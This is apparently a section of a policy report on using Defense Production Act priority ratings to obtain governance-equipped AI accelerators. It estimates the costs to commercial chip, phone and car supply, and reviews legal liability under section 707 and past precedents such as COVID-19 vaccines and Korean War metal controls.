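For a design that doesn't exist yet, a priority rating would save between 5% and 16% of the total time in the best case. Most of the total is engineering work, which a rating can't speed up. If a design firm was too busy to start, though, a rating could move the contract ahead of its other work. If better design tools halved the engineering time, the queues would stay just as long, so a rating would save a larger share of the total.

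A designer starting now could also avoid much of the queue by booking early. By the table's figures, an on-die chip wouldn't be ready for production before February 2029. Its designer could ask for 2029 memory in the summer of 2028, during the normal allocation period, and reserve packaging at about the same time. The designer would have to commit money before knowing whether the chip had passed its security evaluation. If the designer was willing to take that risk, and the suppliers had anything left to sell, a rating would save very little time.

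The queues in December 2026 are also a poor guide to those in 2029. By 2029, Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona and SK Hynix's in Indiana should be open, so a rating could secure more of the inputs if Congress has kept the Defense Production Act in force. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, but it profits from high prices and has reason to encourage early orders. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. If those investors are right, the chip could be ready when suppliers have spare capacity, and a rating would save no time.

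## What would the displaced commercial production cost?

The example order of 100,000 accelerators could cost the commercial market either a few hundred million dollars or more than $4 billion, depending mainly on who uses the governance-equipped chips. If the chips go to cloud companies that would otherwise have bought ordinary accelerators, those companies still get nearly all the computing power they wanted. If they go to inspectors or into a government reserve, commercial customers have 100,000 fewer accelerators, at least for a while.

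### Current prices

The $30,000 assumed so far for each accelerator is low for late 2026. TrendForce (2026) expects Nvidia's Blackwell generation, led by the GB300, to make up more than 70% of the company's high-end shipments this year, so the GB300's price is the best guide to current costs. Nvidia doesn't publish that price, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in the *Methodology* for its chip sales data that a GB300 cost between $38,000 and $49,000 in 2025. Morgan Stanley estimates that the 72 GPUs in a B300 rack cost $2.5 million, or about $35,000 each, as reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. A price of $40,000 is a reasonable middle figure and makes the order worth $4 billion.

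Wafers are a small part of this cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates wafer prices in 2024 and 2025, but some prices have risen since. TSMC planned single-digit percentage increases on its 3nm to 7nm processes for 2026, according to TrendForce. Beebom Gadgets relays a Taiwanese report of a further rise of up to 15% for 3nm in the second half of that year.

| Item | Estimated price | Source |
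|---|---|---|
| 4nm wafer | $16,000–20,000 | Epoch AI |
| 3nm wafer | $17,000–27,000 | Epoch AI; TrendForce |
| 2nm wafer | About $30,000 | TrendForce |
| GB300-class accelerator | $35,000–49,000 | Morgan Stanley; Epoch AI |
| Rubin accelerator | About $55,000 | Morgan Stanley |

At $20,000 each, the order's 4,800 wafers would cost $96 million, or 2.4% of what the finished accelerators sell for. TSMC reported a gross margin of 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026, and 张 gives 66.4% for the third in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. TSMC would therefore earn a gross profit of about $64 million on these wafers, roughly what it would have earned on the commercial wafers they displaced, because rated and commercial orders have similar prices.

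### Chips for the same users

If cloud companies buy the 100,000 governance-equipped accelerators instead of 100,000 ordinary ones and use them for the same work, the total supply of accelerators stays the same, because the new chips take the production slots the ordinary ones would have taken. The rating might still move one cloud company ahead of another. The cost is then the value of any capability each chip loses to the governance features, plus the cost of adding them.

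Nobody has measured the performance loss on a real chip of the stronger kind. If it were 5%, the order would lose computing power worth 5% of $4 billion, or $200 million. The loss would be $40 million at 1% and $400 million at 10%. On-die logic might well reduce performance by less than 5%, since Petrie's security blocks would use less than 0.5% of the transistors. A guarantee processor that inspects and encrypts all of a chip's traffic seems more likely to slow the chip down.

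Redesigning the chip would add to this cost. If 200 engineers worked on it for 18 months at $400,000 a year each, they would cost $120 million, and masks and trial runs might add $50 million. With these assumed figures, the total is about $370 million. The redesign would cost the same whether the government ordered 100,000 chips or five million.

Delay could easily cost more than either the redesign or the lost performance. It can be valued by the rent customers pay for computing time. Neoclouds charged an average of $6.71 an hour for a B300 on 10 October 2026, according to an index in IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), or about $59,000 a year for a chip in constant use. Large customers with long contracts pay much less. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast put the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. A chip of this class needs roughly two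 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a gigawatt powers about 500,000 chips, and the rent for each is $20,000 to $26,000 a year.

On these figures, each month of delay in delivering 100,000 accelerators costs between $170 million and $490 million in computing time. A one-month delay could therefore do as much damage as a 5% loss of performance. A designer can avoid most of this loss by selling the ordinary version until the new one is ready, unless the government bans the ordinary version too early.

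### Chips that serve no commercial customer

A verification agency might instead keep all the chips. Its inspectors could use them to check a company's account of a training run by repeating parts of it, or the government could store them for a future treaty. Commercial customers would then receive 100,000 fewer accelerators over the six months, which would displace up to $4 billion of sales.

For a short delay, that figure overstates the loss to the economy. Nvidia still sells the same number of chips, because the government buys the ones that its other customers don't get. Those customers can use their $4 billion for other things until their accelerators arrive. The economy loses the work that the missing accelerators would have done, and gains whatever value the verification has, which no market price measures.

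If suppliers made up the shortfall six months later, the missing computing time would be worth between $1 billion and $2.9 billion at the rents above. The real loss could be lower for a few reasons:

- Customers can keep older chips running for longer. An H100 still rented for $2.82 an hour in October, four years after its launch.
- Some of the displaced accelerators would have had nowhere to go. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that chips sit in warehouses when data centers lack the electricity to run them.
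- Designers sometimes hold large stocks. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI relays. A customer who urgently needed computing power could use an older chip like that.

In other ways, rent understates the loss. It leaves out the profit AI companies expect to earn from the computing they rent, and the benefit to their customers. The gap between rent and the full loss may be growing, because margins at the large AI companies have risen as the cost of producing each token (the small chunk of text that models read and write) has fallen, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

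The shortage could also last so long that suppliers never have spare capacity to make up the missing chips. At October's hourly rental rate, the computing time lost from one missing accelerator would be worth $40,000 after about eight months, or after two years at the cheapest contract rate. If the shortage lasted until 2030, the loss would be greater than the lost sales.

Most people who use AI services would probably not notice. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, so 100,000 missing accelerators would be less than 0.5% of the stock. The effect would fall mostly on a few customers. A start-up that had planned a training run around one delivery might have to postpone the run, while a large cloud company could move work between data centers.

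Real programmes would often combine replacement purchases with extra demand. If half the chips replaced ordinary purchases and half were additional, the order would displace $2 billion of commercial sales and lose performance worth $100 million, excluding redesign costs. The mix would depend largely on the buyer. A private data-center operator would mostly be replacing accelerators it already planned to buy, while the Pentagon would be replacing some planned purchases and a new verification agency hardly any.

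### When phone, PC or car makers lose out

Apple takes a large part of the output of TSMC's first Arizona fab, so TSMC might make room for the government's wafers by delaying phone processors rather than other accelerators. If 640 phone processors fit on a wafer and 85% work, 4,800 wafers would yield about 2.6 million.

That loss is worth $96 million if one counts only the wafers, but about $1.5 billion if one counts the 2.6 million phones that can't ship without their processors. The larger figure assumes an average phone price of roughly $590. The market researcher IDC had forecast an average of $523 for 2026, up 14%, according to The AI Weekly Brief. It has since raised the forecast increase to about 29%, which implies the $590 price, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

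A wafer of phone processors supports about $320,000 of sales, while a wafer of accelerators supports $840,000. A foundry that wanted to minimise the commercial damage would delay phone wafers first. Phone buyers can also keep their old phones for a few more months with little inconvenience, so their loss is far smaller than the lost sales. But phone processors don't use CoWoS or HBM, so delaying them would free only the wafers.

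The order's demand for memory could affect many more phones. A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes of HBM, so the order needs about 29 million gigabytes. If Nvidia diverts this from its other accelerators, phone makers lose nothing. If memory companies instead make extra HBM on lines that now produce ordinary memory, they give up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM, according to a ratio Micron gave in 2024. The order would then displace 86 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for nearly 11 million phones with eight gigabytes each. Those phones are about 1% of a year's total and would be worth around $6.4 billion at the same average price.

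Phone makers would put less memory in some models and raise prices, so they wouldn't lose 11 million sales. The shortage of 2026 has already forced them to do both. Memory prices nearly doubled in the first quarter alone, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The AI Weekly Brief. The same newsletter cites an IDC forecast that phone sales would fall by 12.9% in 2026, and Android Authority reports that IDC has since forecast a fall of about 14%. Much of the shortage came from memory makers favouring AI chips, so an order that caused them to convert more lines would make it slightly worse.

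The 2021 chip shortage shows how much carmakers can lose when they can't get a cheap part. They cut their chip orders early in the pandemic, and foundries sold the capacity to other customers. In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce the industry's production that year by 7.7 million vehicles and its revenue by $210 billion. Some carmakers parked thousands of nearly finished vehicles while they waited for chips.

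Most car chips use older processes, so an order for 4nm accelerators wouldn't displace them, but an order for separate guarantee processors on a 12nm or 14nm line might. That order would need only about 200 wafers, probably worth around $1 million. Suppose each wafer would otherwise have held 500 processors for driver-assistance systems, and each processor was the last part missing from a $30,000 car. The order would then delay 100,000 cars worth $3 billion, almost as much as the sales displaced by 100,000 accelerators.

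That is an extreme case, because older lines have more spare capacity and carmakers have kept larger stocks of chips since 2021. Still, a foundry choosing which work to delay should consider which products the chips go into as well as what the wafers cost. Commerce could ask about this before approving a rating for the smaller processor.

### Larger orders

A programme to put governance features in most of the world's large data centers would need far more than 100,000 accelerators. Estimating how the cost grows with the size of the programme requires a figure for world output. Epoch AI reports that computing products made up 80–85% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in recent years, and the rest was networking equipment. If the share was 80% in the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold about $86 billion of computing products. At $40,000 for most accelerators and $55,000 for Rubin, that is about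 2 million accelerators.

Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025. World output is therefore probably around 4 million accelerators a quarter, or 8 million in six months, though many are less powerful than a GB300.

Some inputs would run out much sooner than others. The next table compares three order sizes with the supply of each input. The wafer and HBM figures use output in the last quarter of 2025, the latest in Epoch AI's data, so they somewhat overstate the share of supply each order would take. The packaging range runs from Mizuho's forecast of 140,000 wafers a month for 2026 down to 90,000, the low end of Epoch AI's range for the end of the year.

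| Order over six months | Share of 4nm and 5nm wafers | Share of CoWoS packaging | Share of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 0.8–1.2% | 2% |
| 1 million | 4% | 8–12% | 19% |
| 5 million | 19% | 40–62% | 96% |

Even five million accelerators would take less than a fifth of the wafers, but about half of the packaging and nearly all the HBM that the world made in late 2025. HBM output has grown since then, but an order of that size would still leave other accelerator makers very little.

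As the order grows, it displaces more valuable work. A small order takes accelerators from customers who were only just willing to pay $40,000. A very large one also takes them from customers who would have paid several times as much. A simple model can show when this starts to matter. Suppose customers spend the same total on accelerators when supply falls, so that the price rises just enough to divide the same money among fewer chips. If they never get replacements, the value they lose is:

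*value lost = S × ln(N ÷ (N − n))*

Here S is six months of spending, N is the normal number of accelerators and n is the size of the order. With 8 million accelerators at $40,000 each, S is $320 billion. This overstates real spending, since many chips cost less than a GB300, but it keeps the units consistent.

| Order over six months | Share of world output | Rise in price | Cost if the chips replace ordinary ones | Cost if the chips are additional | Setback to growth in new computing power |
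|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.25% | 1.3% | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | 5 days |
| 1 million | 12.5% | 14% | $2.2 billion | $43 billion | 7–8 weeks |
| 5 million | 62.5% | 167% | $10 billion | $314 billion | 13 months |

The cost per additional chip stays close to $40,000 up to about a million accelerators, passes $44,000 at around 1.4 million, and reaches nearly $63,000 at five million. The cost would climb sooner if customers were less willing to give up accelerators as prices rose. For example, if a 1% rise in price reduced demand by only 0.5%, a million additional accelerators would cost $46 billion and five million would cost $533 billion.

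When governance-equipped chips replace ordinary ones, the cost per chip falls with scale because the designer pays for the redesign only once. It drops from about $3,700 each for 100,000 accelerators to just over $2,000 each for five million. A government that wanted millions of these chips would therefore have a strong reason to put them in ordinary commercial service.

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If an order removed 12.5% of output, the remaining sales would fall to the level of seven or eight weeks earlier. The actual setback would be slightly longer, because the diverted chips are more powerful than average.

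Five million accelerators in six months is more than Nvidia's entire output. The government would have to spread the order over a longer period or order from several designers, each of which would need its own version of the governance features.

A later order would take a smaller share of world output, because that output is growing quickly. An on-die design wouldn't be ready for production before February 2029. According to Epoch AI, performance per chip grows about 1.6 times a year. If total computing power keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the number of chips must also grow roughly 1.6 times a year. The world would then make about 22 million accelerators in the first half of 2029, and an order for five million would take about 23% of them instead of 62.5%. An investment slump before then would reduce that output, though it would probably also leave some capacity idle.

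### Effects on prices

In this model, the example order would raise accelerator prices by about 1.3%. Nvidia sells roughly $170 billion of accelerators and related computing products in six months, so the increase would cost its customers $2.2 billion. This money would go to Nvidia, so it isn't a loss to the economy as a whole, but the higher prices could easily matter more to customers than the delayed deliveries.

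Nvidia often rations scarce chips among its customers instead of raising prices to the most they would pay. The effect of displaced production might therefore appear in rental prices, which change much faster than purchase prices. The October rental index for an H100 was 19% above an earlier reading of $2.37 an hour, while purchase prices hardly moved in 2026, according to IntuitionLabs.

The increase could spread to customers who don't buy accelerators. Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips pushed up prices for phones, cars and games consoles in 2025, because the same companies supply memory for all these products. Used-car prices in the United States rose by about 40% in the year to January 2022, partly because chip shortages had limited the supply of new cars. Higher wafer prices alone have a smaller effect on phones. TrendForce relays a report that TSMC's increases, combined with a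 move to its 2nm process, could raise the cost of Apple's next processor by $10 to $20.

### Effects on investment

A company deciding whether to build an American packaging plant has less reason to fear that the government will commandeer it than it might think. The buyer has to pay about as much for a rated order as for a comparable commercial one, so the plant's owner can still profit from high prices in a shortage. The greater risk falls on a customer who has paid in advance for capacity and then has to wait.

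Nvidia's $1.5 billion prepayment to Amkor shows why this could still affect construction. If large customers become less willing to pay in advance, packaging companies would have to raise the money elsewhere. Priority ratings have no force in Taiwan, so a customer might also prefer to reserve capacity there, which would work against the law's aim of strengthening American industry.

An occasional small order should have little effect on where customers sign contracts. Suppose a customer expects a 10% chance each year that the government will take 8% of its slots for six months. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.5, or 0.4% of a year's capacity. A plant in Arizona has other costs and advantages that matter more. If the customer instead expected a 10% chance that the government would take half its slots for a whole year, the expected loss would be 5%, which could well affect where it signs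 its next contract.

Supporters of priority orders can reply that guaranteed orders encourage investment. Nvidia's supply commitments rose by about 40% in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and its suppliers are expanding partly because they can rely on that demand. A government promise to buy several million accelerators over five years could have a similar effect, especially if companies fear the AI boom will end.

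The encouragement comes from the government's promise to pay, since the rating only determines which order the factory makes first. The wafers in the example order are worth $96 million, which is far too little to change TSMC's plans when it expects to spend up to $64 billion on new plants and equipment in 2026. A six-month order would also end before a new packaging line or fab could produce anything.

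## Who bears the loss, and what happened when these powers were used before?

When a rated order delays a commercial customer, that customer normally bears the loss. It can't collect damages from a supplier that complied with the order, and the government usually owes it nothing. Past priority orders have hurt a few companies badly, but rarely in markets with as little spare capacity as the one for AI chips.

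### Why the supplier doesn't pay

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, protects companies from damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A foundry could therefore fill a rated order for governance-equipped chips without first settling whether AI verification counts as national defense. Section 707 is also exempt from the Act's expiry date, as the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* points out, so a lapse on 11 December wouldn't remove protection from suppliers that had already complied with valid orders.

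The leading case on this protection is *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (Fifth Circuit, 1976). Starting in 1965, Eastern agreed to buy nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, later McDonnell Douglas, for about half a billion dollars. Ninety of them arrived late, by about 80 days on average. Eastern sued and won $24.5 million, but the federal appeals court threw out the award and ordered a new trial.

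McDonnell Douglas blamed the delays on the Vietnam War, because its suppliers had put military engines and landing gear ahead of parts for airliners. Both kinds of aircraft had the same DO rating. The Pentagon had wanted to remove the rating from airliners, but dropped the idea when manufacturers informally agreed to put particular military orders first. The trial judge told the jury that only formal ratings and directives could excuse a delay. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because officials could have compelled any company that turned down an informal request. It held that delays caused by such requests were covered by section 707 and by the sales contracts, which excused delays from "governmental priorities".

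The ruling protected McDonnell Douglas only from delays that the military priorities had caused. Eastern argued that bad management at Douglas was the real cause, and the new trial would have had to determine how much delay came from each. A foundry would face the same problem. If poor yields had already put AMD's wafers two months behind and a rated order added two weeks, section 707 would cover only the two weeks. The foundry would need good records of its schedule before and after the order arrived.

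An agency might informally ask a foundry for priority without issuing a rating. *Eastern* suggests that section 707 would still apply if the foundry had good reason to expect a formal order if it refused. But other federal appeals courts don't have to follow the Fifth Circuit, and a foundry that was only doing the government a favor would have a weaker defense. A foundry's lawyers would probably insist on a formal rating.

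A foundry must also choose which customers to delay. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state applies to sales of goods, a seller that can fill only some of its orders because of an unforeseen event must divide what it has fairly among its customers. Section 707 has no such condition. But if a foundry took all 800 wafers a month from one small chip company, that company could argue that the foundry's choice, not the government's order, had caused its loss. The words "directly or indirectly" favour the foundry, but spreading the delay would be safer.

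The protection can also extend to companies further down the supply chain. In *Eastern*, many of the military demands went to the makers of engines and landing gear, yet the court excused McDonnell Douglas for the resulting delays. If another designer's rated order delayed Nvidia's wafers in Arizona, Nvidia could probably use section 707 as a defense if a cloud company sued over late GPUs. The cloud company could then use the same defense against its own customers, and the last customer in the chain would bear the loss.

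### What section 707 doesn't cover

Section 707 gives a supplier a defense in court, but it doesn't make the government pay the supplier's costs. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), a case about Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. The government had used the Act to make chemical companies produce it. Veterans later sued the manufacturers, who set up a $180 million settlement fund, over injuries they blamed on the herbicide. Two of the manufacturers, Hercules and Thompson, asked the government to repay their shares of the fund, about $19 million and $3 million, and their legal costs.

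The U.S. Supreme Court rejected Thompson's argument that section 707 implied a government promise to cover its losses, holding that the section "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". A foundry that paid AMD to avoid a lawsuit over delayed wafers would be in a similar position. Bloomberg Law's *Litigation Risks Related to the Defense Production Act* (2020) warns that a supplier that settles such a claim has no automatic right to recover the money from the government.

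In *Hercules*, the Court also didn't decide whether section 707 covers injuries caused by the product itself. The U.S. Department of Justice had argued that the section protects suppliers only from customers whose orders a priority had delayed or displaced. If a faulty off-switch in a governance-equipped chip shut down a hospital's computers, section 707 might not protect the chip's designer. A separate defense protects contractors that build to government specifications and warn the government of dangers they know about, but it would be harder to use if the designer, rather than the government, had chosen the faulty circuit.

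### Lawsuits in other countries

Section 707 protects an American supplier from a foreign customer that sues in the United States, since it makes no exception for foreigners. The protection is much less certain if the customer sues abroad, because the U.S. Code limits the Act to American territory and an American statute doesn't bind a foreign court. No foreign ruling on section 707 is known, so the outcome would probably depend on the contract and local law.

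Suppose a European cloud company sues Nvidia in Germany because a rated order delayed its GPUs. If the contract excuses delays caused by government orders, Nvidia can rely on that clause and may not need section 707. Without such a clause, Nvidia could ask the German court to take the American order into account. European Union rules let a court give effect to another country's mandatory law if that law makes performance illegal in the place where it was due. This would help Nvidia if the GPUs were due in Texas, but much less if they were due in Frankfurt.

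TSMC could face a similar lawsuit in Taiwan over wafers from Arizona. Taiwan's Civil Code releases a party from an obligation that has become impossible to perform through no fault of that party. The customer might argue that TSMC could have made the wafers at one of its Taiwanese plants, which the rating didn't affect. TSMC would have a stronger defense if the contract specified that the wafers be made in Arizona.

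Section 707 wouldn't protect TSMC if it voluntarily gave the example order priority at its packaging plants in Taiwan, so the company might first ask the Pentagon to cover any claims. But federal officials generally can't promise to pay unlimited future claims, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars them from committing money that Congress hasn't provided.

### Why the delayed customer is rarely compensated

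The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use. But a customer that loses a reserved place on a production line is unlikely to be paid for it under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc. v. United States* (1923), even though such a place can be worth a great deal.

Omnia had a contract to buy 18,000 tons of steel plate from a Pittsburgh mill during 1918 at less than the market price. Omnia's owners had, in effect, paid for the discount in advance by selling machinery and land to the mill. In October 1917 the government requisitioned all the plate the mill would make in 1918 and ordered it not to supply Omnia. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

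The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the contract was Omnia's property but denied compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. The government had dealt only with the mill, and its order made the contract impossible to perform. "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things," the Court wrote. It added that the opposite rule would have made the government liable for an "appalling number" of contracts after the First World War.

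A rated order for chips would affect other customers in much the same way but less severely, since it would delay their contracts without necessarily ending them. Nvidia's prepayment to Amkor for packaging resembles the bargain Omnia's owners made with the mill. If the packaging never came, Nvidia might recover some of the prepayment from Amkor, because a refund probably isn't "damages". Nvidia would have little hope of recovering lost profits from either Amkor or the government.

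Two later cases limit *Omnia*. In *Brooks-Scanlon* (1924), the government took over a customer's contract for a ship under construction, and so got the ship early and below the current market price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the contract and owed compensation. In *International Paper* (1931), the government requisitioned the electricity from a power plant at Niagara Falls, including power that a paper company had leased. The Court ruled that the government owed the company compensation as well.

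An agency that wanted to avoid such claims should therefore place its own order and pay the foundry's price. If it instead took over Nvidia's contract with a US packaging plant to get Nvidia's slots and prices, *Brooks-Scanlon* would support a claim by Nvidia. *International Paper* might also help a designer that leased a packaging line or owned the machines on it, though no known decision has applied the case to a chip-packaging plant.

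### Which past uses resemble the chip market?

A useful precedent for AI chips would involve full production lines, customers who can't easily switch suppliers, and goods that take months to make. Most well-known uses of the Act lack at least one of these features.

| Past use | What the government put first | Who had to wait | Resemblance to a sold-out chip market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft parts, 1966–68 | Military engines and landing gear | Airlines | Close |
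| Drug-filling lines, 2020–21 | COVID-19 vaccines | Patients needing another drug | Close |
| Metals, 1951–53 | Weapons and essential industry | Makers of cars and other consumer goods | Close for an order of millions of chips |
| Masks and gloves, 2020 | American users | Foreign buyers | Weak, because the goods were finished |
| Ventilators, 2020 | A new production line | Hardly anyone | Weak, because the factory was idle |
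| Infant formula, 2022 | Ingredients and factory supplies | Other buyers of those inputs | Weak, because a closed plant caused the shortage |

In the Vietnam case, as with AI chips today, a few suppliers controlled the parts that everyone needed. Douglas's only engine supplier, Pratt & Whitney, was overwhelmed by military demands in 1966. Menasco, a landing-gear company, testified that it would have preferred to serve Douglas, its most important customer, but felt obliged to put the military first. TSMC or an HBM maker might face the same conflict between the government and Nvidia.

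The case also shows how hard it is to measure the loss. Eastern's expert estimated that late aircraft cost the airline $23.4 million in profit. McDonnell Douglas's expert calculated that Eastern saved at least $1.3 million because it didn't have to run the planes. Cloud companies and chip designers could disagree just as widely about the loss from late accelerators, especially if the AI market weakened while the customer waited.

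### Vaccines and the drug that had to wait

In 2020 the US government put priority ratings on many of its contracts for COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine company with a rated contract could place rated orders for vials, filters and disposable bags for growing cells. It could also get priority at contract manufacturers, which fill vials for many drug companies, much as a foundry makes chips for many designers.

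Catalent, one of these manufacturers, also filled vials of Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease sold by Horizon Therapeutics. In December 2020 Horizon announced that vaccine orders had taken its production slots. Its sales of the drug fell from about $344 million in the last quarter of 2020 to about $2 million in the first quarter of 2021, then recovered to about $453 million in the second quarter, after production resumed.

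Horizon's case is probably the best precedent for a small chip designer that loses its place at a packaging plant. The vaccine orders were a small part of American drug production, but they cost Horizon nearly all its sales of an important product for three months. Horizon survived because it sold other medicines and patients still wanted the drug when it returned. A chip start-up with a single product might run out of money before it could resume sales.

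The ratings also caused trouble abroad. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, the head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials for vaccines. The German company CureVac complained that American rules were making supplies hard to get. The ratings didn't ban exports, but an American supplier with more orders than it could fill had to serve its rated customers first. Foreign factories could wait months for a filter or bag that a regulator had approved for their process and they couldn't quickly replace.

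In June 2021 the United States removed the ratings from the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, which it didn't urgently need at home. This should have freed some supplies for other buyers, though FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines* suggested the effect might be small. The vaccines that kept their ratings still needed supplies, and the suppliers were still short of capacity.

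It is hard to tell how much the ratings sped up vaccination. According to *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022), the American programme had produced hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021, but plants in the European Union and India soon overtook it. The government had also paid for factories and promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A chip programme that copied only the ratings would leave out much of what helped the vaccine makers.

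The example order would probably draw milder foreign complaints, because TSMC's Arizona fab mostly serves American designers, who would be the first to face delays. A much larger order could delay GPUs for cloud companies in Europe or the Gulf, whose governments might object as India did.

### Metals in the Korean War

During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power in a way that affected the whole economy. From July 1951, it divided the country's steel, copper and aluminum every three months under the Controlled Materials Plan. Officials estimated the supply and gave each government agency a share. The agencies then passed allotments to manufacturers, who passed parts of them to their own suppliers. According to Schadlow (2025), in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, President Truman defended the policy in 1952 by saying it let him "accept curtailment in civilian production"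 where defense required it.

Car production fell 35%, from about 6.7 million in 1950 to 4.3 million in 1952. The metal limits explain only part of this, since a long steel strike in 1952 also stopped production. Output recovered to about 6.1 million in 1953, when the controls ended.

At current output, an order for nearly three million accelerators over six months would reduce commercial supply by about as much as car production fell in the early 1950s. The 100,000 chips in the example do not require controls of that kind.

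The government paired the wartime controls with heavy investment. Schadlow reports that American aluminum production rose from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954. The added supply reduced the need for rationing, and new fabs and packaging plants would eventually do the same for chips.

Allocating metal was also easier than allocating chip capacity would be. Steel of a given grade can go into a tank or a car, so officials could shift it from one use to another. An allocation office for AI chips would have to match wafers, memory and packaging for each design every quarter.

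### Masks, ventilators and infant formula

In April 2020 FEMA used the allocation power to keep respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves in the United States. Customs officers held export shipments while FEMA decided whether to release them or keep some for American users. The order exempted some established exporters that sold at least 80% of their American production domestically. FEMA could act within days because the masks had already been made. It couldn't use the power in the same way to obtain governance-equipped chips until someone had manufactured them.

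The respirator maker 3M warned that stopping its exports to Canada and Latin America could lead other countries to retaliate. A few days later, it agreed to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its plants in China, and it kept exporting to Canada and Latin America. The Defense Production Act did not apply to the Chinese plants, so the extra supply from abroad came from a negotiated deal.

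That month the government also used a rated contract to buy 30,000 ventilators from General Motors for $489.4 million, according to Levin's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025). GM had never sold ventilators, but it had begun working with Ventec, an experienced ventilator maker, before the President ordered GM to accept the contract. It also had an empty factory because the pandemic had stopped car production. The contract is therefore a weaker precedent for an agency that wants Nvidia to build a new kind of chip, especially since Nvidia has no idle packaging lines.

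Priority ratings didn't address the main bottleneck in the infant formula shortage of 2022. In May, the Biden administration gave formula makers priority for ingredients and factory supplies, but the main cause of the shortage was the closure of Abbott's plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after contamination concerns. The plant restarted in June, but a flood closed it again within two weeks, and shops remained short of formula for months. Giving wafer orders priority while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is sold out would be a similar mistake.

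The most successful recent use of priority ratings may be for the armoured trucks that the Pentagon bought for Iraq. Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave them a DX rating in 2007, which put their makers first in line for steel and parts. Production rose from fewer than 100 trucks a month at midyear to more than 1,000 by December. The trucks already had working designs, American factories could build them, and Congress provided billions of dollars. Governance-equipped accelerators would have neither working designs nor American factories able to build them, though Congress might provide similar funding.

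### Chips and the 2021 shortage

Rated orders for semiconductors are routine when the chips go into weapons. There is no well-known case of the government using a rating to take a large share of a commercial foundry's leading-node capacity.

In the mid-1970s, when steel, aluminum, castings and electronic components were scarce, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that some federal programmes of vital national interest couldn't get priority ratings because they weren't related to defense. It recommended that Congress consider extending the priority power to them. A civilian AI verification agency would have had the same problem then. It has a better chance of getting ratings today because the definition of national defense is broader.

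The Biden administration didn't publicly use the Act's priority power to help carmakers during the 2021 chip shortage. Most of the factories involved were in Asia, where a rating would have had no force. At American plants, a rating would have diverted chips from other industries that were also short of them.

Officials concentrated on gathering information and on diplomacy. In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked chip makers and buyers for details of their stocks, orders and bottlenecks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might compel answers from companies that didn't respond. More than 150 replied, and in January 2022 the department reported that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

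The decision not to use ratings in 2021 doesn't settle whether they would work now. Carmakers needed hundreds of kinds of cheap chip, while the example order is for one product from a few known suppliers, which makes it much easier to rate. But in both cases, US ratings can't compel manufacturers in Asia, where the scarcest production steps still are in 2026.

### Has the Act become too broad?

Critics argue that presidents have turned a wartime law into a way to manage the economy. Grabow calls it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". In 2001, when the government used the Act to keep natural gas flowing to California during an energy crisis, Senator Phil Gramm called it the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". Schadlow's examples of the Act's uses range from biofuels for the Navy to solar panels and fire hoses.

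Governance-equipped chips would give critics another example. Even people who want limits on AI might worry that the next president could use the same precedent to demand chips with different rules.

Much of the critics' evidence concerns subsidies, not priority ratings. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports that Congress put $952 million into the Act's main fund from 2010 to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion from 2020 to 2025. That money supports Title III, which pays companies to expand production. A subsidy can waste public money or favour one company, but it doesn't move another customer's order down the queue.

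Congress is also responsible for much of the expansion. It added emergency preparedness to the definition of national defense in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Levin notes that some commentators consider uses such as clean energy appropriate, while others think they exceed the law's intent. A president who used the broader definition to order chips could fairly say that Congress wrote it, though Congress probably didn't have AI treaties in mind.

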